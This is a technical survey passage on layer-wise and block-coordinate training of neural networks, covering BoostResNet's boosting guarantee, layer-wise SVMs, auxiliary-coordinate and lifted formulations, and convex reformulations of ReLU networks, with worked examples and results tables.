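Few practical networks consist of units that multiply two numbers. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, sought a guarantee for a standard design, the residual network or ResNet. Its building block adds a correction to whatever it receives:

gₜ₊₁(x) = gₜ(x) + fₜ(gₜ(x)).

Here gₜ(x) is the list of numbers that enters block t, called the representation of x, and fₜ is a small network, such as one with a single hidden layer. If fₜ outputs zero, the block passes its input on unchanged. A deeper residual network can therefore compute any function that a shallower one can.

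The proof behind the BoostResNet training method draws on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Boosting trains the classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and adds their outputs to make the final prediction. Classical theory shows that the training error falls exponentially with the number of classifiers if each does slightly better than chance on its weighted examples. A residual network is also a sum, x + f₁ + f₂ + …, but its terms are lists of features rather than votes for a class, so the classical theory does not apply directly.

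To turn features into votes, Huang and colleagues attach a temporary linear classifier to each representation. With labels of 1 and −1, this auxiliary classifier outputs oₜ(x) = wₜ·gₜ(x), scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They then define the weak classifier for block t as a difference,

hₜ(x) = αₜ₊₁oₜ₊₁(x) − αₜoₜ(x),

where each α is a number that training chooses and α₀ = 0. When one adds up these differences, everything but the last term cancels:

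(α₁o₁) + (α₂o₂ − α₁o₁) + (α₃o₃ − α₂o₂) = α₃o₃.

In the theory's "telescoping sum", a sum of weak classifiers has the same output, up to scale, as an ordinary residual network with one classifier at the top. The auxiliary classifiers guide the training of their blocks, and one can discard them afterwards.

Working from the bottom up, the algorithm freezes the representation gₜ and fits the next block fₜ together with its auxiliary classifier and the number αₜ₊₁. It then measures the improvement, reweights the examples and moves on to the next block, until the improvement drops below a threshold. Only the current block has to be in memory, whereas backpropagation through the whole network needs every block.

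### The weak-learning condition

The measure of improvement rests on the "edge" of a classifier, the weighted average of y·o(x) over the training examples. The edge is 1 for a classifier that is right and fully confident everywhere, and 0 for one that is no better than chance. Writing eₜ for the edge of oₜ under the weights in force when it was trained, the weak-learning condition is

(eₜ₊₁² − eₜ²) / (1 − eₜ²) ≥ γ² > 0.

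A second clause requires that the quantities exp(−y·oₜ₊₁) and exp(y·oₜ) have a covariance of zero or less. The first quantity is large where the new classifier is wrong, and the other is large where the old one was right, so the clause excludes blocks that tend to spoil what already worked. If every block meets both requirements, the share of training examples that a network of T blocks misclassifies is at most

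exp(−Tγ²/2).

With γ = 0.3, for instance, 25 blocks guarantee a training error of at most 32%, and 103 blocks guarantee at most 1%.

The proof first bounds the training error by the average of the exponential loss exp(−y·α·o), which is at least 1 whenever the final classifier is wrong about an example. This average then splits into a product with one factor per block. Finally, the covariance clause separates the old classifier's contribution from the new one's, and the formula for the edges shows that each factor is at most √(1 − γ²), which is at most exp(−γ²/2).

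Reweighting makes the condition stricter than Huang and colleagues suggest. They call it mild, on the grounds that a deeper network needs to be only slightly better than the shallower one inside it. Suppose the first classifier gets 80 of 100 examples right, with outputs of 1 or −1. Its edge is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Boosting then gives half of the total weight to the 20 mistakes, which reduces the same classifier's edge to 0. Suppose the next block corrects 10 of the mistakes and makes no new ones. Accuracy rises to 90%, but the new edge is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the condition fails. To satisfy it, the block would have to correct more than 12 of the 20 mistakes. If it corrected 16, the edge would be 0.8 and the left-hand side of the condition would be 0.44.

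Some rearranging shows why the bar is this high. The condition is equivalent to

1 − eₜ₊₁² ≤ (1 − γ²)(1 − eₜ²),

so it already assumes that each block removes a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall. Exponential decay is close to a restatement of that assumption. The theorem's contribution is to translate it from edges on shifting weights into the plain training error. A run that improves steadily but more slowly may still reach a low error, without the theorem's help.

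One can at least check the edges during training, as Huang and colleagues did for a 50-block convolutional network (a type suited to images) trained on photographs of house numbers. The measured γₜ stayed above zero throughout, but they did not check the covariance clause. The size of γ matters as well as its sign. In the house-number experiment, the algorithm stopped when γₜ fell below 0.001. If 25 blocks barely clear that threshold, the two-class form of the bound guarantees only that the training error is at most 99.999%. Larger values in the early blocks would tighten the bound.

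Huang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the test error. The bound is the sum of a training term and a complexity penalty that grows at least linearly with depth, so adding blocks lowers the first term and raises the second. The Basis Learner showed the same trade-off on rotated digits.

### A non-convex problem in every block

To train a block, BoostResNet minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ·α·v·[f(gₜ(xᵢ)) + gₜ(xᵢ)])

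over the weights of f, the auxiliary classifier v and the number α. With f fixed, this is a convex function of the product αv. It is not convex in the weights of f, which is itself a small network with a non-linearity between two sets of weights. Splitting the network into blocks has produced many small non-convex problems instead of one large one, and as Blum and Rivest's three-unit network showed, small ones can be hard too.

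The theory relies on an "oracle" for this step, a procedure assumed to return a good enough block. The experiments used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, as the oracle, with backpropagation inside the block. BoostResNet's guarantee therefore comes from boosting, not from convexity. One advantage is that the block only has to meet the weak-learning condition and need not be optimal. But no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find such a block.

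XOR illustrates how BoostResNet differs from the Basis Learner. Every linear classifier has an edge of 0 on the four points. A block with four ReLUs can raise the edge to 1, because (|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|)/2 equals x1·x2 on all four points and each absolute value can be built from two ReLUs. The same four ReLUs can also cancel the x1 or x2 that the block passes on. The Basis Learner finds x1·x2 by going through six products, while BoostResNet has to search for the weights of the four ReLUs and can end at other weights.

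The boosting weights also drop out of the formula. After t blocks, the weight of an example is proportional to exp(−y·αₜ·oₜ), and in the objective for the next block this factor cancels against the αₜoₜ that hₜ subtracts, leaving the ordinary exponential loss of the network built so far. Suggala, Liu and Ravikumar, in *Generalized Boosting* (2020), proved more generally that with the exponential loss, BoostResNet is equivalent to an older greedy technique by Bengio and colleagues, which trains each new layer to predict the labels. Boosting therefore contributed an analysis of a known procedure more than a new way of training.

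The experiments compared BoostResNet with end-to-end training of the same networks from the same starting weights. On MNIST, the networks had fully connected blocks with 1,024 hidden units each. End-to-end training got worse as the networks grew deeper, even on the training set, while BoostResNet continued to do well. The other two tests used convolutional networks with 25 blocks on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

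| Test accuracy (%) | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BoostResNet alone | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| End-to-end, same number of updates | 83 | 80 |
| BoostResNet, then long end-to-end training | 96.8 | 88.1 |
| Long end-to-end training alone | 96.8 | 90.0 |
| Classical boosting of separate blocks | 92.3 | 87.1 |

After 300 million gradient updates, BoostResNet had reached 93.8% on the house numbers and end-to-end training only 83%, but end-to-end training overtook it with about 70 times as many updates. Networks that started with BoostResNet did best after a second phase, not covered by the theorem, in which backpropagation adjusted all the layers together. On CIFAR-10 the greedy start may have done lasting harm, since the refined network finished 1.9 points behind one trained end to end. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to an architecture that overfits this dataset. Classical boosting,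 which combines the predictions of separate blocks, also beat BoostResNet on CIFAR-10 before refinement, though it used five times as many updates.

### Mistakes that later blocks inherit

Suggala and colleagues identify a reason why greedy training can fall short. If the first block maps two examples from different classes to the same representation, then gₜ and fₜ(gₜ) are the same for both examples, and so is their sum. Every later representation is therefore also the same for both, and the network must misclassify at least one of them, however deep it is. If the two representations are only very close, later blocks of limited complexity will have difficulty separating them. Unlike greedy training, end-to-end training could still change the first block.

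The Basis Learner largely avoids this problem because its output layer takes input from every layer, and each new layer multiplies the previous layer's units by first-layer units. Capping the first layer's width can still discard information permanently. *Generalized Boosting* (Suggala et al., 2020) proposes two remedies. In the first, which resembles the Basis Learner's approach, each new block receives the original input plus a weighted sum of all earlier representations, so it can recover what a bad block lost. The second makes the blocks more complex as the network grows. Both improved on existing layer-wise methods and sometimes came close to end-to-end training. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, they did not outperform end-to-end training but need much less memory.

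### Blocks fitted by least squares

A more recent descendant of BoostResNet brings convexity back. Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025), in *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, keep the residual architecture but never train the weights inside the non-linearity. Their method, RFRBoost, draws those weights at random and trains only a matrix A that maps the resulting features into the representation:

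gₜ₊₁(x) = gₜ(x) + η·A·rₜ(x).

Here rₜ(x) is the list of random features, computed from the current representation and the original input, and η is a learning rate. The output is a linear function of A because the non-linear part stays fixed. Under squared loss, choosing A is therefore a least-squares problem with a small penalty on large weights, and Zozoulenko and colleagues give an exact formula for its solution. The algorithm then refits the output layer, again by least squares, and adds the next block.

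This method's guarantee on the training error needs no weak-learning condition. Setting A to zero would leave the network unchanged, so the exact solution cannot raise the training error. Because the problem is convex, moving only part of the way to that solution, with η below 1, cannot raise it either. Refitting the output layer cannot increase the sum of the error and the penalty. As with the Basis Learner, though, the error may stay the same if the random features are useless.

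Zozoulenko and colleagues again use a boosting-type condition to bound the expected loss on new data. They assume that every layer's features can approximate, to a stated degree, the direction in which changing the representation lowers the loss fastest. They also assume that each block trains on a fresh share of the data, so with 10,000 examples and 10 blocks, each block would get 1,000.

In tests on 91 tabular datasets of at most 5,000 rows each, RFRBoost did slightly better than residual networks trained end to end and was much faster. On the classification tasks, its average accuracy was 85.3%, against 85.1%, and one fit took about 2.5 seconds instead of 21. XGBoost, a popular method that boosts decision trees, also reached 85.3%. On an artificial task with nine concentric rings of points and only two numbers in each representation, RFRBoost reached 99.7%, while end-to-end training averaged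 73.2% and in one illustrated run separated only two of the rings. On four larger datasets, with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 rows, end-to-end networks eventually overtook RFRBoost on three. Random features are quick to fit, but their inner weights cannot adapt as more data arrive.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

None of these proofs explains when a greedy method will find the features a task needs. The method can fail, as with the product of three inputs, because a layer that would be essential later may show no benefit when the algorithm has to choose it. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe settings where this does not happen.

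Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, studies data in which each example has many labels arranged in a hierarchy. Labels at the bottom are simple functions of the input, and each higher label is a simple function of labels below it, where "simple" means the sign of a low-degree polynomial. In a picture, a low label might record a dark region or a curved line, and a higher one might record a leaf. Daniely proves that training a network one layer at a time with stochastic gradient descent can learn all the labels, with a small error on new examples. The number of examples, the size of the network and the running time all grow only polynomially. The algorithm does not need to know which labels belong to which level.

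The result covers functions that the greedy methods above could not learn from the final label alone. One example is the product of twenty inputs, each 1 or −1. If the training data also include labels for the inputs themselves and for x1·x2, x1·x2·x3 and so on, each of these products is the product of two simpler labels. Each layer then has an easy task and a direct training signal for it. According to Daniely, earlier results of this type covered only functions that shallow circuits can compute, whereas this class contains functions that require great depth.

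The theorem assumes that every training example comes with all the labels that apply to it, but Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually come with just one. He argues that the internet as a whole may supply something like the full hierarchy, because people there have described many things at many levels of detail. This is a conjecture about data, and the proof does not depend on it.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) use ordinary pairs of inputs and labels generated by a random grammar, in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols until it reaches the raw input. They prove that training each layer separately is enough to learn the target if the intermediate layers receive a clean signal from the labels and the relevant features are at least weakly identifiable. The product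 of twenty inputs, with no intermediate labels, does not meet these conditions at the first layer.

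## Re-solving one layer of an existing network

A greedy method trains each layer once. Block coordinate descent instead keeps the architecture fixed and returns to each layer many times, improving it while holding the others fixed, so a later pass can change a poor early layer. ReLUs make the subproblem for a hidden layer non-convex. Researchers have either solved a series of convex problems that bound this subproblem from above or added variables that split the network into single layers.

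### The loss as a difference of convex functions

Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2016), in *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs*, took the route of convex upper bounds. Their networks use only piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of numbers. The last layer is an SVM that gives each class a score. For an example whose true class is y, the loss is the largest value, over all classes c, of

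Δ(c, y) + score(c) − score(y),

where Δ is 0 if c is the true class and 1 otherwise. If the true class scores 2, and its rivals score 1.5 and 0, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when the true class leads every rival by at least 1. The training objective is the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.

If only one layer can change, each score is a piecewise-linear function of that layer's weights. Every such function is the difference of two convex functions, each of which is the maximum of several linear ones. Take a single ReLU with weight w and input 1, whose output is the score of the true class, and a single rival that always scores 0. The loss is 1 for negative w, falls in a straight line to 0 at w = 1 and stays there. This is not convex, but it equals

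max{w, 1} − max{w, 0},

and both terms are convex. The non-convexity comes entirely from the minus sign.

To split a deep network in this way, Berrada and colleagues keep two numbers, p and q, for each unit. Both are convex functions of W, the weights of the layer being trained, and their difference p − q is the unit's ordinary output. A positive weight in a later layer multiplies both numbers. A negative weight multiplies both by its absolute value and swaps them, since −(p − q) = q − p. A ReLU turns p − q into max{p, q} − q, which is again a difference of convex functions. Applying these rules through to the output gives the loss as C(W) − G(W), where C and G are both convex.

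### The concave-convex procedure

Minimising a difference of convex functions can still be very hard. The concave-convex procedure, an established method that Berrada and colleagues apply to each layer, looks for an approximate solution:

1. Run every training example through the network with the current weights Wₜ. Record which linear piece each unit uses on the path to the score of the true class. For a ReLU, this means recording whether it is on or off.
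2. Replace G with the linear function that these pieces define. It equals G at Wₜ and lies on or below G everywhere else.
3. Minimise C minus this linear function, which is a convex problem. The solution is Wₜ₊₁.
4. Return to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when the objective no longer improves noticeably.

In the one-weight example, let λ = 0.1, so the objective is the loss plus 0.05w². At w = 0.2 the objective is 0.802. The unit is on, so step 2 replaces max{w, 0} with w. The convex problem is then to minimise max{w, 1} − w + 0.05w², which gives w = 1. The true objective at w = 1 is 0.05, its lowest possible value.

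The objective cannot rise, because step 3 minimises an upper bound on it. Call the bound U. Subtracting something smaller than G leaves something larger, so U is at least as high as the objective everywhere, and the two are equal at Wₜ. Therefore

objective(Wₜ₊₁) ≤ U(Wₜ₊₁) ≤ U(Wₜ) = objective(Wₜ).

The middle step holds because Wₜ₊₁ minimises U. When the algorithm moves to another layer, it starts from the objective value it has already reached, so the guarantee extends to whole passes through the network.

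Starting at w = −0.5 can lead to a worse result. The unit is off, so step 2 replaces max{w, 0} with 0, and the convex problem becomes max{w, 1} + 0.05w². Its solution is w = 0, which lowers the objective from 1.0125 to 1. At w = 0 the "on" and "off" pieces tie. An implementation that records "off" will stay there, with the objective at 20 times its best value, much as the two-weight network can stay at the origin. This qualifies premise 2 of the argument for convex layers. Each convex problem has a global solution, but that solution minimizes the upper bound rather than the layer's own objective.

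### An exact step size

The convex problem in step 3 is a structured SVM, an SVM that chooses among a very large set of possible answers. Each answer consists of a class and a choice of linear piece for every unit that follows. With 1,000 ReLUs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices for each class. A single forward pass can still find the highest-scoring one because each unit can take its maximum separately.

Berrada and colleagues solve the dual of this problem. It has a non-negative multiplier for every pair of a training example and a possible answer, and the multipliers for each example add up to 1. Leaving aside a term introduced below, the dual problem is to minimise

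(λ/2)‖Aα‖² − bᵀα.

The vector α lists the multipliers. A holds the features of each answer and b holds the Δ values, both scaled by constants. This is a convex quadratic program.

The solver, block-coordinate Frank-Wolfe, works on one training example at a time. A forward pass finds the answer that most violates the required margin under the current weights, and a backward pass computes that answer's features. The solver then moves a share γ of the example's multipliers to that answer. The dual objective is quadratic in γ, so a formula gives the best value between 0 and 1, and the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate.

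The practical algorithm departs from the theory in several ways. It adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖W − Wₜ‖², with μ = 10λ, which lets the solver start at 10/11 of the current weights instead of at zero. This does not affect the proof, because the penalty is zero at Wₜ. The solver stops once a full pass over the data improves the dual by less than 1%. For convolutional layers, Berrada and colleagues also search only over rival classes and reuse the linear pieces from step 1. The inequality above requires a solution at least as good as Wₜ, which progress on the dual does not by itself ensure. On MNIST, the training objective still fell at every iteration of the procedure.

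### What it added to trained networks

Every test of the layer-wise SVM started with a network that gradient methods had already trained. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Adadelta and Adagrad, like Adam, adjust their own step sizes. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Berrada and colleagues also doubled the length of each gradient run to check whether longer training would do as well as the layer-wise SVM.

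| Training | CIFAR-10 objective | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 objective | CIFAR-100 test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adadelta, 100 epochs | 0.113 | 84.42 | 0.204 | 58.71 |
| Adadelta, 200 epochs | 0.054 | 85.02 | 0.088 | 58.03 |
| Adadelta, 100 epochs, then layer-wise SVM | 0.038 | 86.62 | 0.052 | 61.20 |
| Adam, 100 epochs | 0.113 | 84.18 | 0.221 | 58.32 |
| Adam, 200 epochs | 0.055 | 82.55 | 0.088 | 57.81 |
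| Adam, 100 epochs, then layer-wise SVM | 0.034 | 85.52 | 0.059 | 60.17 |
| Adagrad, 1,000 epochs | 0.059 | 83.15 | 0.201 | 54.00 |
| Adagrad, 2,000 epochs | 0.009 | 83.84 | 0.044 | 54.55 |
| Adagrad, 1,000 epochs, then layer-wise SVM | 0.012 | 83.43 | 0.062 | 53.97 |

Running the layer-wise SVM after Adadelta raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.2 points, while doubling the Adadelta run added only 0.6. Each option took roughly an hour and a half in total. Better optimisation explains only part of the gain, since Berrada and colleagues credit the penalty on moving away from the current weights with helping the networks generalise.

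The longest Adagrad runs reached the lowest training objective on both CIFAR datasets and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the long run took 21 hours, against about 12 for the shorter run followed by the layer-wise SVM. The long run still had lower test accuracy than Adadelta followed by the layer-wise SVM. Berrada and colleagues claim that their approach always improves on variants of backpropagation. It always lowered the starting network's training objective, but after Adagrad, test accuracy fell by a few hundredths of a point on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

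The final objective also depends heavily on the starting point. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure with the same architecture and penalty ended at 0.038, 0.034 or 0.012, depending on which gradient method was used first. A method that found global optima would have ended at the same value each time.

The CIFAR networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its mean and spread over the current batch of examples. That operation is not piecewise linear, so the team froze the means and spreads after gradient training, which made normalisation a linear step.

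For a larger test, the team took a publicly available VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The layer-wise SVM retrained only the dense layers and the SVM layer, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. After two days on one graphics processor, accuracy on the validation images had risen from 73.30% to 73.81%. The team did not run a longer gradient baseline because it would have taken too much time, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have gained as much. It does show that the method can handle a large layer, since storing the features compactly cut the memory needed for the first dense layer from 7,600 GB to 20 GB.

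### Turning activations into variables

The other route changes the problem before solving it. In a network with two hidden layers, the output depends on the first layer's weights only through a chain of functions. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2012), in *Distributed optimization of deeply nested systems*, cut the chain by treating the output of each hidden layer as a separate unknown. For every training example, they introduce lists of numbers z₁ and z₂ and require that

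z₁ = σ(W₁x) and z₂ = σ(W₂z₁).

With these constraints the new problem has the same minimisers as the original. Their "method of auxiliary coordinates" then replaces the constraints with penalties. With a linear output layer and biases left out, the objective for each example is

‖y − W₃z₂‖² + μ‖z₂ − σ(W₂z₁)‖² + μ‖z₁ − σ(W₁x)‖².

No term now contains more than one layer. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights with the activations fixed and improving the activations with the weights fixed, while gradually increasing μ. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang show that, under mild assumptions, the minimisers of the penalised problem lead to a minimum of the original problem as μ grows without limit, though not necessarily the global minimum.

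The separation makes the work easy to divide, because each hidden unit is a separate regression problem in the weight step, and so is each training example in the activation step. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang report that their method's speed grew in proportion to the number of processors. The method can also choose the size of each layer during training. With 50 candidate sizes for each of two layers, an ordinary search would have to train 2,500 networks, but each round of this method compares only 100 single layers. However, the method has to solve for many more unknowns. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, has about 1.8 million weights and would need 120 million auxiliary variables if the method processed all the images at once.

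In the two-weight linear network, the penalised objective is (w2·z − 1)² + μ(z − w1)². Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the algorithm updates z first. With μ = 100, the best z is about 0.504, barely changed from 0.5. With μ = 0.01, the best z is about 1.94, and the penalised objective drops from 0.5625 to about 0.02. The weights have not changed, though, so the network's real loss is still 0.5625. In this example, the next update removes the mismatch by setting w1 to 1.94. With thousands of examples and far fewer weights, there may be no weights that reproduce all the updated activations.

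Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang therefore watch the real error and increase μ when the error stops improving. At the end they discard the auxiliary variables, run the data through the network as usual and refit the last layer. They prove that this final step cannot increase the real training error.

### Which subproblems become convex

In the penalised objective above, W₃ and z₂ each appear only in squared linear expressions, so the subproblem for each is least squares. But W₂ and z₁ are inside the activation function, and fitting even a single ReLU by least squares can be intractable in the worst case. Separating the layers therefore does not make every subproblem convex.

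Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang point out that the variables can instead represent the input to each hidden unit. The constraint on the second layer is then c₂ = W₂σ(c₁), which is linear in W₂, so every hidden layer's weights can be found by least squares, but c₁ is now inside the activation function. Each way of splitting the network puts the non-linearity in a different place, as the table shows for squared loss.

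| New variables for each hidden unit | Subproblem for hidden weights | Subproblem for the new variables |
|---|---|---|
| Its output | Generally not convex | Generally not convex, except in the last hidden layer |
| Its input, before the activation function | Least squares | Generally not convex |
| Both input and output | Least squares | Least squares for outputs, one-variable problems for inputs |
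| Its output, with the ReLU as a constraint | Least squares | Convex quadratic program |

Taylor, Burmeister and colleagues use both kinds of variable in *Training Neural Networks Without Gradients* (2016). Their solver is based on ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which combines penalties with multipliers like those in duality theory. Berrada and colleagues note that the method spreads the computation over many machines and has an exact formula for every update in a piecewise-linear network.

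Some of these updates have exact formulas without being convex. Suppose the output variable of a ReLU is 3 and the layer below supplies −1. With equal penalties, the best input c minimises

(3 − max{c, 0})² + (c + 1)².

This function has a local minimum of 8 at c = 1 and another of 9 at c = −1, so it is not convex. One can still minimize it exactly by computing both and taking the smaller. The algorithm requires an exact solution to each subproblem, and convexity is only one way to get it.

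Zhang and Brand, in *Convergent Block Coordinate Descent for Training Tikhonov Regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), remove the ReLU differently, using the fact that its output, max{s, 0}, is the non-negative number closest to its input s. They replace the equation z = max{s, 0} with the penalty (z − s)² and the constraint z ≥ 0, which "lifts" the problem into a larger space without an activation function. Finding all the activations with the weights fixed is then a convex quadratic program, and finding the weights with the activations fixed is a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the weights.

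This lifted problem differs from the original, because it charges units for being off. If s = −3, a ReLU outputs z = 0, yet the penalty is 9. Training therefore has a reason to push s towards zero, even where the network already computes the right value. Li, Fang and Lin's lifted proximal operator machines (2018) avoid this with a penalty built from the activation function itself. For a ReLU, up to a constant factor, it is

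(z − s)² − min{s, 0}², with z ≥ 0.

The second term cancels the unwanted contribution, so the penalty is zero exactly when z = max{s, 0}. The penalty is still convex in z for fixed s and in s for fixed z. Since s is linear in the weights, optimizing one layer's weights with the other variables fixed is also a convex problem. The overall problem remains non-convex because s is the product of one layer's weights and the activations of the layer below.

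### Tying the penalty to the real loss

If each update solves its subproblem exactly, the penalised objective cannot rise. As the two-weight example showed, we can infer little from this about the network's actual loss without a link between the two. Liu, Ng and Gu (2026) provide one for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, in *A Layer Separation Optimization Framework for Cross-Entropy Training in Deep Learning*.

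A small mismatch in an early layer can grow on its way to the output, and a fixed penalty doesn't account for this growth. Suppose the first layer's variable is off by 0.01 and two later linear layers each multiply by 10. The output is off by 1, but a penalty of weight 1 adds only 0.0001 to the objective. Liu and colleagues instead multiply each layer's penalty by the product of the squared sizes of all later weight matrices. In this example the factor is 10² × 10² = 10,000, and the penalty becomes 1.

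With these weights, they prove that a network of L layers satisfies

real loss ≤ C·√(L − 1)·(separated loss),

where the separated loss is the square root of the penalised objective divided by the number of examples. The constant C depends on the steepest slope of the activation function. It is 2 for tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. With 20 layers, a separated loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees a cross-entropy below about 0.09. If the activation function is steeper than 1, C grows exponentially with depth.

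Liu and colleagues use auxiliary variables for the inputs to the activation functions, so least squares gives the hidden weights exactly. They update the auxiliary variables and the output weights by gradient steps, shrinking each step until the objective does not rise. They prove that a full round of updates never increases the separated loss if the steps are small enough, all the variables stay bounded, and the activation function is smooth and bounded, which rules out ReLU. The theorem does not show that the loss approaches zero, and they list stronger convergence results as future work.

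They compared the method with ordinary gradient descent, using tuned learning rates and ten random starts. The first task was to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a circle, with 3,000 training points. The second used similar data from the moving boundary in a physical simulation. The third was MNIST, with small convolutional networks. The table gives average accuracy on the training data after 10,000 iterations.

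| Task and network | Gradient descent (%) | Layer separation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 3 layers of width 10 | 99.10 | 99.83 |
| Circle, 10 layers of width 10 | 84.09 | 99.86 |
| Circle, 20 layers of width 10 | 52.27 | 99.40 |
| Moving boundary at the start, 20 layers of width 20 | 76.70 | 96.49 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers with 4 channels | 94.42 | 99.80 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers with 4 channels | 95.97 | 99.68 |

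Plain gradient descent has trouble training narrow 20-layer networks, and on the circle it did little better than guessing. Layer separation trained them reliably. The baseline had neither Adam's adaptive step sizes nor residual connections, so it is less clear how the method would compare with what practitioners use. Each iteration of layer separation also solves a least-squares problem for nearly every layer, so equal numbers of iterations do not mean equal work. Liu and colleagues make no claim about running time because they wrote the two programs in different software. They report no test accuracy for MNIST, where each run trained on one subset of images for 200 iterations before switching to another.

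### A proof that reaches the global minimum

A separated loss that never rises may still settle far from zero. Akiyama (2025) writes in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* that earlier proofs for block methods on neural networks, including Zhang and Brand's, showed convergence only to stationary points. Akiyama proves that a block method can bring the penalised objective below any positive number, for any number of layers. When the objective is zero, the auxiliary variables match what the network computes and the network fits every label, so its weights are a global optimum.

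The proof works backwards from the labels. With a single output and several units in the last hidden layer, it is easy to choose activations that give each example its correct output. The proof then finds activations one layer down that produce the chosen ones. Akiyama assumes that the hidden layers are equally wide and that the activation function always rises with at least some minimum slope, which makes it invertible. The algorithm clips the singular values of the initial weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs, to the range 3/4 to 5/4, so that the square matrices between the hidden layers stay invertible. One can then work out exact targets for each layer down to the first, which is the only layer that has to match its targets directly from the data.

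For that last step, Akiyama assumes that there are no more training examples than input features and that the examples are linearly independent. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with an output weight of 1 and a leaky ReLU, which outputs z for positive z and 0.5z for negative z. The examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) have labels 2 and −1. Inverting the leaky ReLU gives targets of 2 and −2 for its input, and the first-layer weights (2, −2) produce both targets.

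The algorithm makes all its updates by gradient steps and never calls a convex solver. A hidden layer's subproblem may not be convex, but because the layer is invertible, the subproblem has exactly one solution with zero error, and gradient descent approaches that solution at an exponential rate. The number of gradient computations needed to reach a target error of ε grows only with the square of log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors.

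The first layer does most of the fitting. To keep the later matrices invertible, the proof limits their learning rate so strictly that none of them changes by more than 1/4 in total, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. In a network of width 30, this is at most about 6% of the initial size of a matrix between hidden layers. The permitted learning rate also shrinks exponentially with depth. Akiyama emphasises that the result lies outside the neural tangent kernel theory because the weights may move by an amount that does not vanish as the network grows. That is accurate, but the theorem does not show that the hidden layers learn useful features one after another.

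Ordinary ReLUs need changes to the architecture because they cannot output −1, which would make some targets unreachable. Akiyama adds skip connections, which carry each layer's input past its ReLUs as in a residual network. The method also sets negative activation targets to zero and keeps the output weights fixed at their random starting values. With these changes, a similar theorem holds.

The experiments used 500 artificial examples, each with 600 random inputs and a label produced by a network with one hidden layer. The trained networks had four hidden layers of 30 units. With the leaky ReLU, the training loss fell steadily, but it stalled at around 0.001 without clipping singular values. The ReLU version also worked, but it failed to converge without its skip connections. All the step sizes were 1, far above what the theorem allows for the later layers, so the runs support the algorithm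 more than they test the theorem under its own conditions. Akiyama also derives a bound on the gap between training and test error, but one of its factors is about 28,000 for a network of this size.

The condition on the data is the most serious limit. A linear model can already fit any labels exactly on such data, as with the genetic measurements of 1,000 patients. In the example above, the linear weights (2, −1) fit the labels exactly. The theorem guarantees zero training error only on data where a linear model could achieve it without a deep network. It does not cover XOR, which has four examples and two inputs, or CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Akiyama notes that with more examples than inputs the algorithm still behaves well, except for an error left over in the first layer. This error is small if the inputs can nearly reproduce the targets passed down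 from the later layers, but the theorem does not establish when real data will meet that condition.

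## Turning the whole training problem into a convex one

A block method may solve every subproblem exactly and still not find the network's best weights. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, avoid this by formulating a single convex problem whose solution gives globally optimal weights for both layers. Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, give a motivation close to premise 1, that non-convexity complicates optimisation and limits theoretical understanding. However, the convex problem grows so fast that most applications solve a reduced version of it.

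### From hidden units to activation patterns

The network has m hidden units and computes

f(x) = α₁·max{x·u₁, 0} + … + αₘ·max{x·uₘ, 0},

where uⱼ holds the hidden weights of unit j and αⱼ is its output weight. An extra input that always equals 1 takes the place of the biases. With n training examples as the rows of a matrix X, and their labels in y, training minimises

½‖Σⱼ αⱼ(Xuⱼ)₊ − y‖² + (β/2)·Σⱼ(‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

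The subscript + sets negative entries to zero. The second term is weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, and the theorem depends on it.

This objective is non-convex because of the ReLU and because αⱼ multiplies uⱼ. On the training data, the ReLU's effect depends only on the unit's activation pattern, meaning the record of which examples switch it on. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors but only finitely many patterns. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane. As u turns through a full circle, each example switches on once and off once, so n examples allow at most 2n patterns. A hundred points allow at most 200, out of 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable records. The general limit is

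P ≤ 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and r is the rank of the data, the number of linearly independent columns in X.

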